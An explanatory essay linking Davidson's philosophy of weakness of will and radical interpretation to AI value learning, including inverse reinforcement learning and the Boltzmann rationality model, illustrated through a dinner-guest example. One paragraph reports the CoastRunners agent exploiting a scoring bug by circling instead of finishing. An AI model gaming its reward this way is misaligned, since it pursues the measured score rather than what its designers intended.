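# Attributing values to people who act against their own judgement: Davidson's paradox of irrationality and the learning of preferences from behaviour

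## What does it take to read a person's values off their behaviour?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher of mind, language and action with a long-standing interest in how we explain what people do. On his account, we look for the beliefs and desires that made an act reasonable for that person. This is usually easy, but it gets hard when people do something unreasonable by their own standards, because a successful explanation can make the act look reasonable after all. Computer scientists who work on value learning face a similar difficulty. They want to build machines that work out what people value by watching how they choose, but some of those choices are mistakes.

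A small example shows most of the difficulty. Anna is at a friend's dinner on a weeknight. She likes wine but has to be up early, and she decides that one drink is best, all things considered. She has it, and then the host comes round with the bottle. Anna knows that this would be her second drink and still thinks she would do better to stop, but she holds out her glass anyway. This is ordinary behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) asks its readers whether they have never had a drink or two more than they thought best.

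### Explaining an act by its reasons

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and intentions propositional attitudes. These are mental states directed at a content, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Different people can take different attitudes to the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of one person who hopes that snow is white and another who believes it without hoping it. Anna believes that the bottle holds wine, and she wants it to be the case that she drinks some more.

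A reason explanation pairs a desire with a belief. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called such a pair a "primary reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. He used "desire" very broadly, to cover moral convictions, social conventions, lifelong tastes and passing whims. Wanting to do something in this sense is much weaker than thinking it worth doing. Davidson remarked that a man might want all his life to drink a can of paint and never believe, even at the moment he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

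A belief and a desire must meet two conditions to explain an act. First, they must make the act look worthwhile to the agent in at least some respect. If Anna wants the taste of wine and believes that the glass will provide it, she has a reason to take the glass, though she may also have many reasons not to.

The pair must also have caused the act. Davidson defended this claim in a 1963 essay against philosophers, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, who thought that giving someone's reasons was different from giving causes. He argued that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns on the television because she is lonely, although she also has a favourite programme to watch. Either reason would make the act sensible, but she acted only on the first. Davidson saw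 no way to distinguish the two except by saying that loneliness caused the act and the programme did not.

Anna's case can go the same way. She likes the taste of wine, and she also does not want to seem cold to her host. Suppose that only her concern for the host moved her. Then "she took it because she likes wine" is a false explanation, even though she does like wine and did believe that she was getting some. (Davidson granted that his two conditions are not quite sufficient, since a belief and a desire can cause an act by some freak route. Anna reaches for her drink in the ordinary way.)

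Another guest sees only an arm holding out a glass. Many pairs of belief and desire would explain that.

| What Anna might want | What Anna might believe |
|---|---|
| More of the taste of wine | The bottle holds wine |
| To please her host | A refusal would give offence |
| To sleep well before an early start | A second drink will help her sleep |
| To have no more alcohol tonight | The bottle is the alcohol-free kind |

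Suppose Anna wants no more alcohol but mistakenly believes that her second drink contains none. Her arm moves exactly as it would if she wanted another alcoholic drink. In general, an observer who is free to adjust the beliefs they attribute to a person can explain the same act by different desires, even opposite ones.

More observation helps, up to a point. If Anna reads the label first, the alcohol-free explanation becomes unlikely, provided she reads it correctly and believes it. The guest could also ask her. But her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and it counts as evidence only if she is sincere, knows what she believes and wants, and means by her words what the guest means by them. Davidson concluded that nobody can assign attitudes to a person one at a time, from single choices or remarks, because each attribution makes sense only alongside many others.

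### Acting against one's better judgement

So far nothing makes Anna's second drink irrational. What does is her own verdict on it.

Whether it is puzzling to act against a judgement depends on the kind of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two invented people. Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal, although he judges the cereal healthier. This puzzles nobody, because health is only one consideration and Jimmy evidently thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Joseph does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered, and here we start to wonder whether the description of the case is correct. Philosophers use "better judgement" to mean a person's overall verdict on which available act is best, given everything that person takes to matter. The verdict need not be wise.

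Akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. "Weakness of will" and "incontinence" are other names for it. Davidson's definition has three parts, and all three hold of Anna:

- She takes the second drink intentionally.
- She believes that an alternative, declining, is open to her.
- She judges that, all things considered, it would be better to decline.

The definition doesn't require her judgement to be right. Her act would still be akratic if a second glass did her no harm and made the evening better, because it conflicts with what she herself thinks best. Akrasia also doesn't have to involve choosing pleasure over duty. Davidson described someone lying comfortably in bed who remembers that he has not brushed his teeth, weighs the matter, judges that he would do better to stay where he is, and then wearily gets up and brushes them.

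Several other things look like akrasia to an observer, and one is ignorance. If the host had quietly topped up Anna's glass, she would have gone past one drink without meaning to. An act can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a person who intentionally flips a light switch may also unintentionally alert a prowler outside. Similarly, Anna would intentionally drink what was in her glass, but she would not intentionally have a second drink.

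She might instead have changed her mind. When the bottle arrives, she reconsiders and decides that two drinks would be best after all. She may be judging poorly, and she may regret it later, but she is doing what she thinks best when she acts. Her act is akratic only if she still judges, as she acts, that she should not do it.

Compulsion is harder to distinguish from akrasia, since people who give in to temptation often say they could not help it. If a craving really had overpowered Anna, her act would not be free, and so it would not be akratic. But people can give in without losing control. The philosopher J. L. Austin gives the example of helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream bombe at his college's High Table, when it has been cut to give each diner one. He does not snatch the portions or wolf them down, and he observes that people often succumb "with calm and even with finesse."

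The other guest sees the same behaviour in each of these cases, but what it shows about Anna's values differs. If she did not know that she was having a second drink, the drink is no evidence that she wanted a second. If she changed her mind, it shows that she now prefers two. If a craving overpowered her, it is evidence of the craving and perhaps not of much that she cares about. If she acted akratically, she freely chose the second drink while judging that she should not have it, and both the choice and the judgement are hers.

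### Value learning

One reason to have a machine infer people's values from their behaviour is that it is easy to make mistakes when writing down a goal by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an AI system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. Its designers did not care about the score itself. Inferring the goal from what people do might avoid such mistakes.

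Armstrong and Mindermann offer a convenient version of the field's vocabulary for this. A reward function states numerically how much an agent values each act in each situation. A policy describes what the agent does in every situation. The planner is whatever turns the agent's reward function into a policy, including her skill at getting what she values as well as her biases, forgetfulness and limits. A decomposition of an observed policy is a pair of planner and reward function that together yield that policy.

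Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. Ng and Russell gave an early statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the observer sees a policy and assumes that it is optimal. Even with that assumption, more than one reward function fits the policy. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change which acts are best, but this ambiguity is mostly harmless because the order of preference stays the same. A reward function that gives every act zero is a more serious problem, because it makes every policy optimal.

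Assuming optimal behaviour causes a more basic problem in Anna's case. If whatever she does is best by her own reward function, then that function must assign at least as much reward to the second drink as to stopping. This rules out akrasia. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse course, and an algorithm of this kind has much the same claim built in as a premise.

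If we drop the premise, the planner can vary too, and Anna's policy has at least two decompositions. In one, she values the second drink more than stopping, and her planner picks whatever she values most. In the other, she values stopping more, and her planner picks what she values most except when somebody is standing over her with a bottle. Both predict that she holds out her glass. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot determine from behaviour alone which decomposition is right, even by favouring simple hypotheses.

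### The Boltzmann formula

The usual compromise is to assume that people choose better options more often, with random errors. This is Boltzmann rationality, and it fixes the planner by a formula. The probability that an agent picks an act *a* is proportional to exp(β × the value of *a*), or, written out in full:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, Q(a'))}$$

Here Q(*a*) is the value of the act in the agent's present situation, including the immediate reward and the rewards she can expect later. The sum runs over all the acts open to her. β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably she chooses the better option. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses β as an index of how consistent an individual's decisions are.

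Suppose a second drink is worth 1 to Anna tonight but will make tomorrow worse by 2, so accepting has a value of −1 and declining has a value of 0. With β = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability that she accepts is 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or about 27%. With β = 3, the probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or just under 5%. At β = 0 it is 50%, and as β grows without limit it approaches 0.

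The size of β is meaningful only relative to the unit of value because, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by differences in value. An Anna who cares more, with a gap of 3 and a β of 1, accepts exactly as often as an Anna who is steadier but cares less, with a gap of 1 and a β of 3.

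*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the formula from two axioms. Roughly, the odds between two acts must not depend on which other acts are available, and a more valuable act must be more likely to be chosen. But these axioms are conditions on patterns of choice, and a rule can satisfy them without describing the thinking behind the choices.

To learn values, the observer runs the formula backwards, from acts to rewards. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, describes the procedure. The observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies together the probabilities that the function gives to the observed acts, and updates. Suppose the guest initially thinks it equally likely that declining is better for Anna by 1 and that accepting is better by 1. With β = 1, seeing her accept a second drink once leaves a 27% chance that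 she values stopping more. If she accepts at three dinners, the chance falls to about 5%. With β = 3, it falls that far after one dinner. So the more reliable the guest assumes Anna to be, the fewer lapses it takes to convince the guest that she values the second drink more than stopping. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in general, repeated mistakes throw the inference off if the observer assumes that errors are random.

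Random error is also an odd description of what Anna did, because she took the drink for a reason and may well do so whenever this host brings out this bottle. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, make a related complaint about the standard way of training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a two-option version of the Boltzmann formula converts their choices into rewards. Developers typically hold β fixed, which amounts to assuming that people's errors are uniform noise rather than systematic bias.

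The philosopher looking for Anna's reasons and the machine estimating her reward function therefore have the same evidence. Anna judged on reflection that she should have one drink, though they may be unable to learn this, and she freely chose to have two. What should an observer conclude she values?

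## How can someone judge one act better and freely do another?

Some philosophers have argued that a person's judgement and free choice never really conflict. If they are right, an observer would not have to decide between Anna's judgement and her choice.

### Denying that it happens

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates denies the popular view that people often recognise what is best and then do something else because pleasure or pain has overcome them. His denial covers people who merely believe that a better course is open, as well as those who know it. Aristotle conceded more to the popular view, though it is hard to say exactly what he held. On Davidson's reading in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), passion or pleasure keeps the weak-willed person from fully forming the judgement, so that they have knowledge only in the way that a drunk man muttering the verses of Empedocles has it. On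 this reading, Anna might say "I should stop" without quite judging that she should.

The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave the denial a modern argument in books published in 1952 and 1963. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The function of a judgement such as "I ought to decline" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
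3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command addressed to oneself does, such as "Let me decline."
4. So "I ought to decline" entails "Let me decline", and anyone who accepts the first must accept the second.
5. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, if the moment has come and one is physically and psychologically able.

It follows that if Anna is able to decline and doesn't, she does not sincerely judge that she ought to decline. Hare thought that the judgement follows from the action, which is a stronger claim than that people's actions are good evidence of their judgements. So the other guest, seeing Anna's outstretched arm, would need to find out only whether she was able to refuse.

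The argument depends mostly on step 5, which Hare called a tautology. Anyone who thinks Anna can sincerely tell herself to put the glass down and still keep hold of it will deny that it is a tautology.

Hare knew that people often seem to act against their judgement, and he redescribed such cases in two ways. Some people, he argued, are unable to do otherwise, like Medea, whose emotions left her psychologically powerless to resist. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, to report other people's standards. If Anna says "I really ought to stop" and means only that most people would tell her to, she hasn't made a judgement of her own that her act could conflict with.

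Austin's example of calmly taking two portions of ice cream is a good reply to the claim that people who act against their judgement are unable to do otherwise. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they call the other act "better" only in inverted commas, meaning that other people would call it better, because Austin said only that he was conceivably going against his principles. A convincing case has to show that the judgement was the person's own and that she still held it when she acted.

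Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, gives the example of a divorce lawyer who has heard scandalous stories from a famous client. She knows that repeating them would be unfair to the client and could end her career, and she has often resisted the temptation. At a party where everyone is gossiping, she tells one of the stories and immediately thinks that she has done something very stupid. Tenenbaum thinks it simpler to say that she acted against her judgement than that she briefly changed her mind. Changing her mind would be at least as irrational, because she would have dropped a stable, well-founded judgement for reasons she could easily recognise as bad, then returned to it a minute later, with no new information either time.

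This argument works best when the judgement is as firm as the lawyer's. The psychologist George Ainslie found that people discount future rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences as a reward gets close. On Tuesday someone may prefer to wake up sober the following Monday, but by Sunday evening, as he walks into the bar, he may prefer to drink. If his judgement shifts along with his preference, he never acts against it. Anna's verdict was only a few minutes old when the bottle came round, so an observer would need to know more about her before ruling out such a shift.

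Hare also argued that the alternative to his view was worse, because if judging an act best had no special connection with doing it, failing to do it would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another. Anna's behaviour does seem odder than that. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly says that without some special connection, working out what it would be best to do would be like working out what it would be chic to do, which matters only to people who happen to care about being chic. So anyone who rejects Hare's conclusion still has to explain why better judgements normally guide what people do.

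### Davidson's two principles

Davidson's 1970 paper *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* addresses this question. He had reason to worry about it because his own theory of action holds that reasons cause acts. If they do, it is natural to suppose that the strongest reasons are the strongest causes, and then nobody would ever act on the weaker ones.

The three-part definition that Anna's second drink meets comes from this paper, and Davidson deliberately left some traditional conditions out of it. The agent doesn't have to know that the other act is better, since believing it is enough to create the puzzle. She also doesn't have to have decided or intended to do the better thing. Someone who makes a decision and later goes back on it may have changed her judgement in between, and that would not be incontinence. (Richard Holton has since argued that going back on a resolution is what people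 ordinarily mean by weakness of will.)

The puzzle comes from two principles about judging, wanting and acting:

- **P1.** Suppose an agent believes that she is free to do either *a* or *b*. If she wants to do *a* more, then *a* is what she will do, provided that she intentionally does one of the two.
- **P2.** An agent who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*.

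Anna judges declining better than accepting, so by P2 she wants to decline more than she wants to accept. She believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she will decline if she intentionally does one or the other. But she intentionally accepts. So it seems that either one of the principles must be false or Anna's case must be impossible.

The obvious response is to give up P2, because people often say that they ought to do something but don't want to. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* recommends this and replaces P2 with a subtler link between judgement, desire and behaviour. Davidson thought that such remarks prove little, because the speaker often means by "ought" only what the community expects, or by "want" only what she finds personally attractive. In his broad sense of wanting, someone who sincerely thinks she ought to do something will show some inclination to do it. He admitted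 that he could not make this defence conclusive, but added that the puzzle will come back for any word that can convincingly replace "wants" in both principles.

Davidson also denied that the puzzle supports Hare's theory of what moral words mean. Hare had argued that moral weakness is a problem only if moral judgements are prescriptions, and that they must be prescriptions because moral weakness plainly is a problem. Davidson replied that P2 concerns what happens when somebody makes a judgement, whatever its content. Even if "better" just means "productive of more pleasure", a person could still hold that everyone who believes an act will produce more pleasure wants to do it more, and would then face the same difficulty.

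### A judgement that stops short

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered" in his definition. In his 1963 essay, he thought that the conclusion a person acts on follows deductively from her reasons, but by 1970 he considered this a mistake. Anna knows that the wine tastes good and that she has to be up early. If the first fact entailed that accepting is better and the second entailed that declining is better, she would contradict herself just by having reasons on both sides.

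Davidson proposed that judgements like these are conditional on reasons, much as judgements of probability are conditional on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Hercule Poirot. Colonel Mustard looks guilty given that the murder weapon belongs to him, but innocent given that he has an alibi. Poirot can accept both judgements without contradiction. He can also judge that all the evidence he has seen points, on balance, to Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it, since he may want more evidence first.

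In symbols, a conditional judgement has the form pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*). Here *r* is a reason or a set of reasons, and pf stands for *prima facie*, which in this context means something like "in so far as". An all-things-considered judgement has the same form, with *r* expanded to take in everything the agent thinks relevant. However large *r* becomes, the unconditional judgement that *a* is better than *b* does not follow logically. On Davidson's account, Anna might make all of these judgements:

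| What Anna judges | What the judgement is conditional on |
|---|---|
| Accepting is better | The taste of the wine |
| Accepting is better | Her host's feelings |
| Declining is better | Her early start |
| Declining is better | Everything she takes to be relevant |
| Accepting is better | Nothing |

These claims do not contradict each other, because P1 and P2 apply to what Anna judges unconditionally, whereas incontinence requires only that she act against a judgement conditional on everything she takes to be relevant. Anna weighs all her reasons and judges that, in light of them, declining is better. But she then judges unconditionally that accepting, rather than declining, is better, based on the taste of the wine and her host's feelings. By P2 she wants to accept more than she wants to decline, and by P1 she accepts. Her action fits both principles but is still incontinent, because it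 goes against her judgement based on all her reasons.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same account of someone who eats a cake because it is delicious and leaves the greater harm to her health out of her conclusion. When Davidson identified intentions with unconditional judgements in 1978, it became clearer that the agent draws a conclusion in favour of the worse act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out. This account also answers Davidson's worry about causes, because the reason that is strongest as a cause need not be the one that the agent thinks gives her the best grounds for acting.

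Davidson still thought that people like Anna are irrational, even though she has not contradicted herself. They break what he called the principle of continence, which is to "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". He compared it to the rule that we should believe the hypothesis best supported by all the relevant evidence we have. Anna weighed all her reasons but then drew her conclusion from only some of them. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* (Bayne, 2003) quotes a later formulation, in which the principle only prohibits a person from intentionally doing one thing while judging, on all the considerations she thinks available, that something else she could do would be better.

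Anna does have a reason for accepting, since she likes the wine. She has no reason, by her own lights, for accepting *rather than* declining, because she had already counted her liking for wine when she judged that declining was better. Davidson wrote that such an agent finds "something essentially surd" in her own behaviour, meaning something that she cannot make sense of. (He returned in 1982 to whether an observer can make sense of it, and Nomy Arpaly has denied that such acts are always irrational.)

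### Acting against an unconditional judgement

Most later philosophers have admired this solution without accepting it. The commonest complaint is that people can go further wrong than Davidson allowed.

Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. A friend points out that Sam's reasons for abstaining are plainly stronger and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that, and that he is drinking even though he thinks it would be best to abstain.

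On Davidson's account, Sam must have stopped where Poirot did. He judges that his reasons favour abstaining but has not concluded that abstaining is better. The only sign of this in the story is that he is drinking. Anyone who infers from his drinking that he can't have reached the conclusion is arguing as Hare did, an irony the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. David Pears, who also thought that people can act against an unconditional judgement, wrote at length about what he called "last-ditch akrasia", in which a person reasons completely and correctly but fails to act on the conclusion.

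Henden (2004), in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, raises further objections. Someone who accepts another drink against his judgement would probably deny, if asked, that drinking is better than going home, and mean it. Davidson has to say that the drinker is wrong about his own judgement. The reasoning Davidson attributes to him is also stranger than ordinary weakness. It is like the reasoning of someone who believes that all his evidence makes it more probable than not that smoking causes cancer, and concludes from this that it probably doesn't. We would think that person mad, but people who have one drink too many do not usually seem mad.

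Two other cases in the same paper cast doubt on the idea that an intention is a judgement that one act is better than another, though neither involves weakness. In Bratman's example, someone can stop at either of two bookshops on the way home and thinks them equally good. He picks one and intends to go there, without judging it better. In the other case, a tram driver whose brakes have failed knows that two men are working on one of the two tracks ahead, but not which one. He steers towards the track where he thinks they are less likely to be. He intends to take that track, but he doesn't know whether it is the better one.

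Henden suggests weakening the judgement. When a person acts, she may accept only that the act is worth doing, or good enough to do, a judgement that involves no comparison with anything else. Anna could then judge that a second drink is worth having and still concede that stopping would be better. This keeps the old idea that people act for the sake of something they see as good, and it fits what Sam says about himself. It also means giving up P1 and P2 together, because Sam really judges abstaining better and still drinks.

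Alfred Mele loosens the connection between judgement and desire further. He argues that the strength of a desire can fail to match how highly the person rates its object, partly because a reward that seems close can move people more than they think it is worth. This easily explains the cases of Sam and Anna. But the larger the gap between what a person wants and what she thinks worthwhile, the more the desire looks like an alien force acting on her, and the harder it is to say that she acts freely.

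### Does the conditional reading fail?

Paul Grice and Judith Baker objected in 1985 to Davidson's claim that an all-things-considered judgement is conditional. Their argument, as Henden (2006) reconstructs it in *The role of all things considered judgements in practical deliberation*, starts from the question of what it takes to make such a judgement.

Anna may have weighed every relevant reason available to her and still suspect that she has missed some. Even if she correctly believes that she has weighed them all, she may think she ought to find out more before making up her mind, perhaps by checking how early she has to leave. So Grice and Baker require her to judge that her judgement is "optimal", meaning that she has taken account of every relevant reason she has and has made whatever effort the occasion called for to find others.

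If the evidence so far makes it probable that Mustard is guilty, more evidence could still overturn that conclusion without showing that any of the earlier evidence was false. Philosophers call such a conclusion defeasible. Grice and Baker hold that a judgement must be defeasible to be conditional in Davidson's sense. But if Anna's judgement is optimal, no further reason could overturn it, since any reason that did would show that the judgement had not been optimal. She is therefore committed to judging, without qualification, that declining is better. If she draws the opposite conclusion, she is like the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story, who grants *p*, grants that if *p* then *q*, and refuses to grant *q*. It is hard to believe that people in Anna's position make that mistake. Grice and Baker think it much more likely that they reach the right conclusion and fail to act on it.

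Davidson replied in the same year that "all things considered" can mean several things. His distinction between conditional and unconditional judgements fits many of these meanings, and the incontinent person is irrational in different ways on different readings. Bayne judges this reply weak, and Henden complains that Davidson gave no reading that avoids the objection. Henden's complaint seems fair, because Davidson needs a judgement that is complete enough to count as Anna's better judgement but that still leaves her a real step to take before she concludes that declining is better.

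Henden tries to supply the missing step himself, using Joseph Raz's distinction between first-order and second-order reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against an act, as rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on other reasons. Suppose a friend gives Smith the full documents for an investment and tells him that the offer ends that evening. Smith studies them and judges, on all the relevant reasons, that accepting would be best. But he has had a couple of glasses of wine and doesn't trust himself to decide. The wine gives him a second-order reason not to act on his judgement that night, though it is no reason to think the investment worse. Smith can therefore rationally hold back even though he has overlooked nothing that bears on the investment.

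If that is right, an all-things-considered judgement is defeasible after all, and Grice and Baker's argument fails. Henden accepts that the principle of continence then can't hold universally, because Smith is rational even though he does not do what he judges best on all the relevant reasons. Henden replaces it with the principle that one should always act on an undefeated reason.

The defence works less well for Anna than for Smith. Her first drink might give her a reason to distrust her judgement, but that would be a reason to put off deciding, which she could do by leaving her glass on the table, and not a reason to hold it out. Henden would say that her reasons for declining were undefeated and that she failed to act on them. This describes her fault well, but it fits Sam equally well, and Sam has reached an unconditional conclusion. So the conditional reading may survive Grice and Baker's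 objection as an account of how someone can judge an act best, all things considered, without yet being committed to it, but it does not show that everyone who acts against a better judgement has stopped at that conditional judgement.

### Weakness and compulsion

If people can act against even an unconditional judgement, it is harder to explain why Anna's act is free. Gary Watson raised this problem in a 1977 paper, using the example of another woman who has a drink against her better judgement. On the usual view, she could have resisted if she was weak, but not if she was compulsive.

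Watson asks why the weak drinker didn't resist, if she could. Perhaps she decided that resisting was not worth the effort, but then she changed her mind about what was best and did not act against her judgement. Perhaps she underestimated the effort it would take, but that mistake about herself is a different fault from weakness. Having ruled out these explanations, Watson argues that she was unable to resist. He still distinguishes weakness from compulsion: a weak person gives in to desires that someone with normal self-control could have resisted, whereas compulsive desires would defeat even normal self-control. On this view neither person could have resisted at the time, so Anna's second drink would not count as akratic.

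One reply is that people can have an ability and fail to use it. A golfer who has holed hundreds of short putts may miss the next one, but nobody concludes that she has lost the ability. Freedman (2017) describes akrasia in these terms, as a failure of control rather than an absence of it. There can also be evidence that the person had the ability, as when Tenenbaum's lawyer had kept quiet on many earlier occasions. Similarly, if Anna would have put her glass down at once had her employer walked in, then her desire for the wine was not strong enough to make her drink no matter what else was at stake.

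Watson could answer that an employer's arrival would have given Anna an extra motive, so declining then would show that she could have declined with help but leave open whether she could have declined without it. The underlying disagreement is about what being able to decline means. If it means that she would have declined with exactly the motives she had, then nobody who acts against a better judgement is able to do otherwise. If it means that she would have responded to a good range of reasons for stopping, then many ordinary drinkers are able to decline, probably including Anna. Davidson's theory favours the second meaning because, on his view, every intentional act has causes, and so an act can be both caused and free.

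An observer can also look for a difference that Watson noticed in 1975. People who act on a desire are normally trying to satisfy it, whereas someone who acts compulsively is only trying to get rid of it. If Anna lingers over her second glass and enjoys it, that is some evidence that she wanted the wine and wasn't merely looking for relief from a craving, though it doesn't prove that she could have turned it down.

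## How much rationality must we assume before we can attribute any values?

To call Anna's second drink akratic, we have to know what she judged best. People usually tell us such things in a language we understand. But suppose the other guest doesn't know a word of Anna's language. He sees her hold out her glass and hears her say something to the host, and he has to work out from evidence like this what she believes, what she wants and what her words mean. Davidson named this task radical interpretation in a 1973 article. Interpreters rarely start with so little evidence, but Davidson thought the exercise would show how our attributions of belief, desire and meaning depend on each other.

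### More unknowns than equations

How much someone will give for a gamble depends on how much she values the prize and how likely she thinks she is to win it. Suppose Anna will give up at most 2 units of value for a ticket that wins a case of wine if it rains tomorrow. She may value the wine at 4 units and put the chance of rain at 50%, or value it at 10 and put the chance at 20%. If an observer knew either her values or her beliefs, he could work out the other from her choices, but he knows neither.

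Language adds a third unknown. Whether Anna accepts a sentence as true depends on what it means and on what she believes. If she points at the bottle and sincerely says something, she may be saying that it holds wine, which she believes, or that it holds grape juice, which she mistakenly believes.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to separate belief from desire, in an essay published in 1931. His method has three steps:

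1. Find an event that the person thinks has an even chance. Suppose Anna prefers wine to beer. Offer her either wine on heads and beer on tails, or beer on heads and wine on tails. If she doesn't mind which she gets, she thinks heads and tails equally likely, provided she doesn't care about the coin itself.
2. Use that event to compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that pays A on heads and D on tails and one that pays B on heads and C on tails. Then A and D together are worth as much to her as B and C together, so she gains as much by getting A instead of B as by getting C instead of D.
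3. Once there is a scale of value, use other gambles to measure how likely she thinks other events are.

The method works only if Anna's choices fit together in a rational pattern. Davidson stressed that this requirement restricts how her preferences relate to each other and to her beliefs, but does not restrict what she ultimately values. For example, she may care only about wine, as long as her preferences are consistent.

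### Davidson's experiments with small bets

Davidson had tried out Ramsey's idea in a laboratory long before he wrote about radical interpretation. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes 1955) describes experiments that the three finished at Stanford in 1954. They asked people, one at a time, to choose between pairs of gambles for a few cents. They set the value of losing 4 cents at −1 and winning 6 cents at +1, then looked for the amounts that each person valued at −5, −3, 3 and 5. If these numbers measured value, they would also predict the person's choices among other gambles. An earlier experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had assumed that people's degrees of belief matched the true odds, and Davidson's team used Ramsey's even-chance event to avoid that assumption.

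Fifteen of the 19 subjects chose as if they were maximising expected value by their own scales. For 12 of those 15, value did not rise in proportion to money. When the team measured eight people again later, seven gave much the same answers. The team also tried to measure what probability seven people assigned to an event with a true chance of one in four. They succeeded with five, four of whom treated the event as less likely than it was.

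These results show that Ramsey's method can work on real people, though only in favourable conditions. The experimenters waited until the end of each session to pay out, because their pilot studies had shown that winning and losing during a session changed people's choices. They could not derive a scale of value for four subjects. Those four presumably wanted to win money like everyone else, so it would be strange to conclude that they had no desires.

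People also choose differently when they face the same options twice. Davidson and Marschak's *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) lists several ways to treat this. An experimenter can say that the subject made a mistake. He can say that he was wrong to count the options as the same, since a dollar now may differ from a dollar in ten minutes. Or he can say that the subject was indifferent, though he would then probably find indifference everywhere. Davidson and Marschak preferred to build the inconsistency into the theory. On their definition, a scale of value fits a person if she is at least as likely to choose *a* over *b* as *c* over *d* exactly when *a* exceeds *b* in value by at least as much as *c* exceeds *d*. The two-option Boltzmann formula meets this condition when β is fixed and above zero. But an observer who uses the formula has already decided to treat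 inconsistency as a matter of probability, when the same choices could also be deliberate responses to different options.

### Why charity is not a courtesy

The guest cannot describe gambles to Anna, so he starts with which sentences she accepts and rejects. Suppose she regularly accepts a certain sentence when there is fresh coffee on the table and rejects it when there is none. He will reasonably guess that it means the coffee is ready. In doing so, he assumes that she notices coffee in front of her and believes what she sees. Without this assumption, he could give the sentence almost any meaning and adjust the beliefs he attributes to her to match.

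Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* quotes his advice to look for an interpretation that finds the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. He thought an interpreter should be more willing to attribute a mistake about something hidden than about something in plain view, and about a single case than about a general regularity.

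Philosophers disagree about how charitable the guest should be. On a strong reading, he should maximise agreement between himself and Anna. On a weaker one, which the encyclopedia traces to a 1973 paper by Richard Grandy, he should only avoid, as far as possible, attributing mistakes to her that he can't explain. Suppose the guest saw the host fill a bottle labelled alcohol-free with ordinary wine. Maximising agreement favours an interpretation on which Anna also knows that it is wine. If the guest instead imagines himself in her place, with only the label to go by, he will attribute to her the false belief that it is alcohol-free. The weaker reading seems better here, because a person who had only the label to go by would make that mistake.

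Davidson thought the guest couldn't decline to be charitable and simply find Anna badly confused, because of how we identify attitudes. Someone who believes it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to pick up an umbrella. If she also believes that whenever it rains it pours, she will expect a downpour. If we said that a person believed it was about to rain, but that she drew no such conclusions, took no precautions despite wanting to stay dry, and didn't connect the belief with clouds or water, it would be unclear why we should call this a belief about rain. The example illustrates holism, the general view that an attitude is the attitude it is partly because of its relations to many others.

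If holism is right, finding that Anna has any attitudes involves finding that they mostly cohere, so the guest can't first discover what her attitudes are and then check whether they are mostly rational. Mistakes require background beliefs for the same reason. Anna can be wrong about the bottle only if she has enough ordinary beliefs about bottles and wine for her mistake to be about that bottle.

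This argument supports some parts of charity better than others. It is hard to see how Anna could have beliefs without respecting some logic and evidence, but it is much less clear that she has to share the guest's idea of a good evening. According to the encyclopedia, a weak reading of charity lets people differ more in practical reasoning than in basic logic, and more still in desires and values. So the guest may need to assume that Anna's wants make sense together, but not that they resemble his own.

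### Irrational by whose standards?

In his 1985 essay *Incoherence and Irrationality*, Davidson asks what irrationality can be if every thinker has to be largely rational. He answers that it is always an inconsistency within one person, so a single belief or act, however odd, is not irrational on its own.

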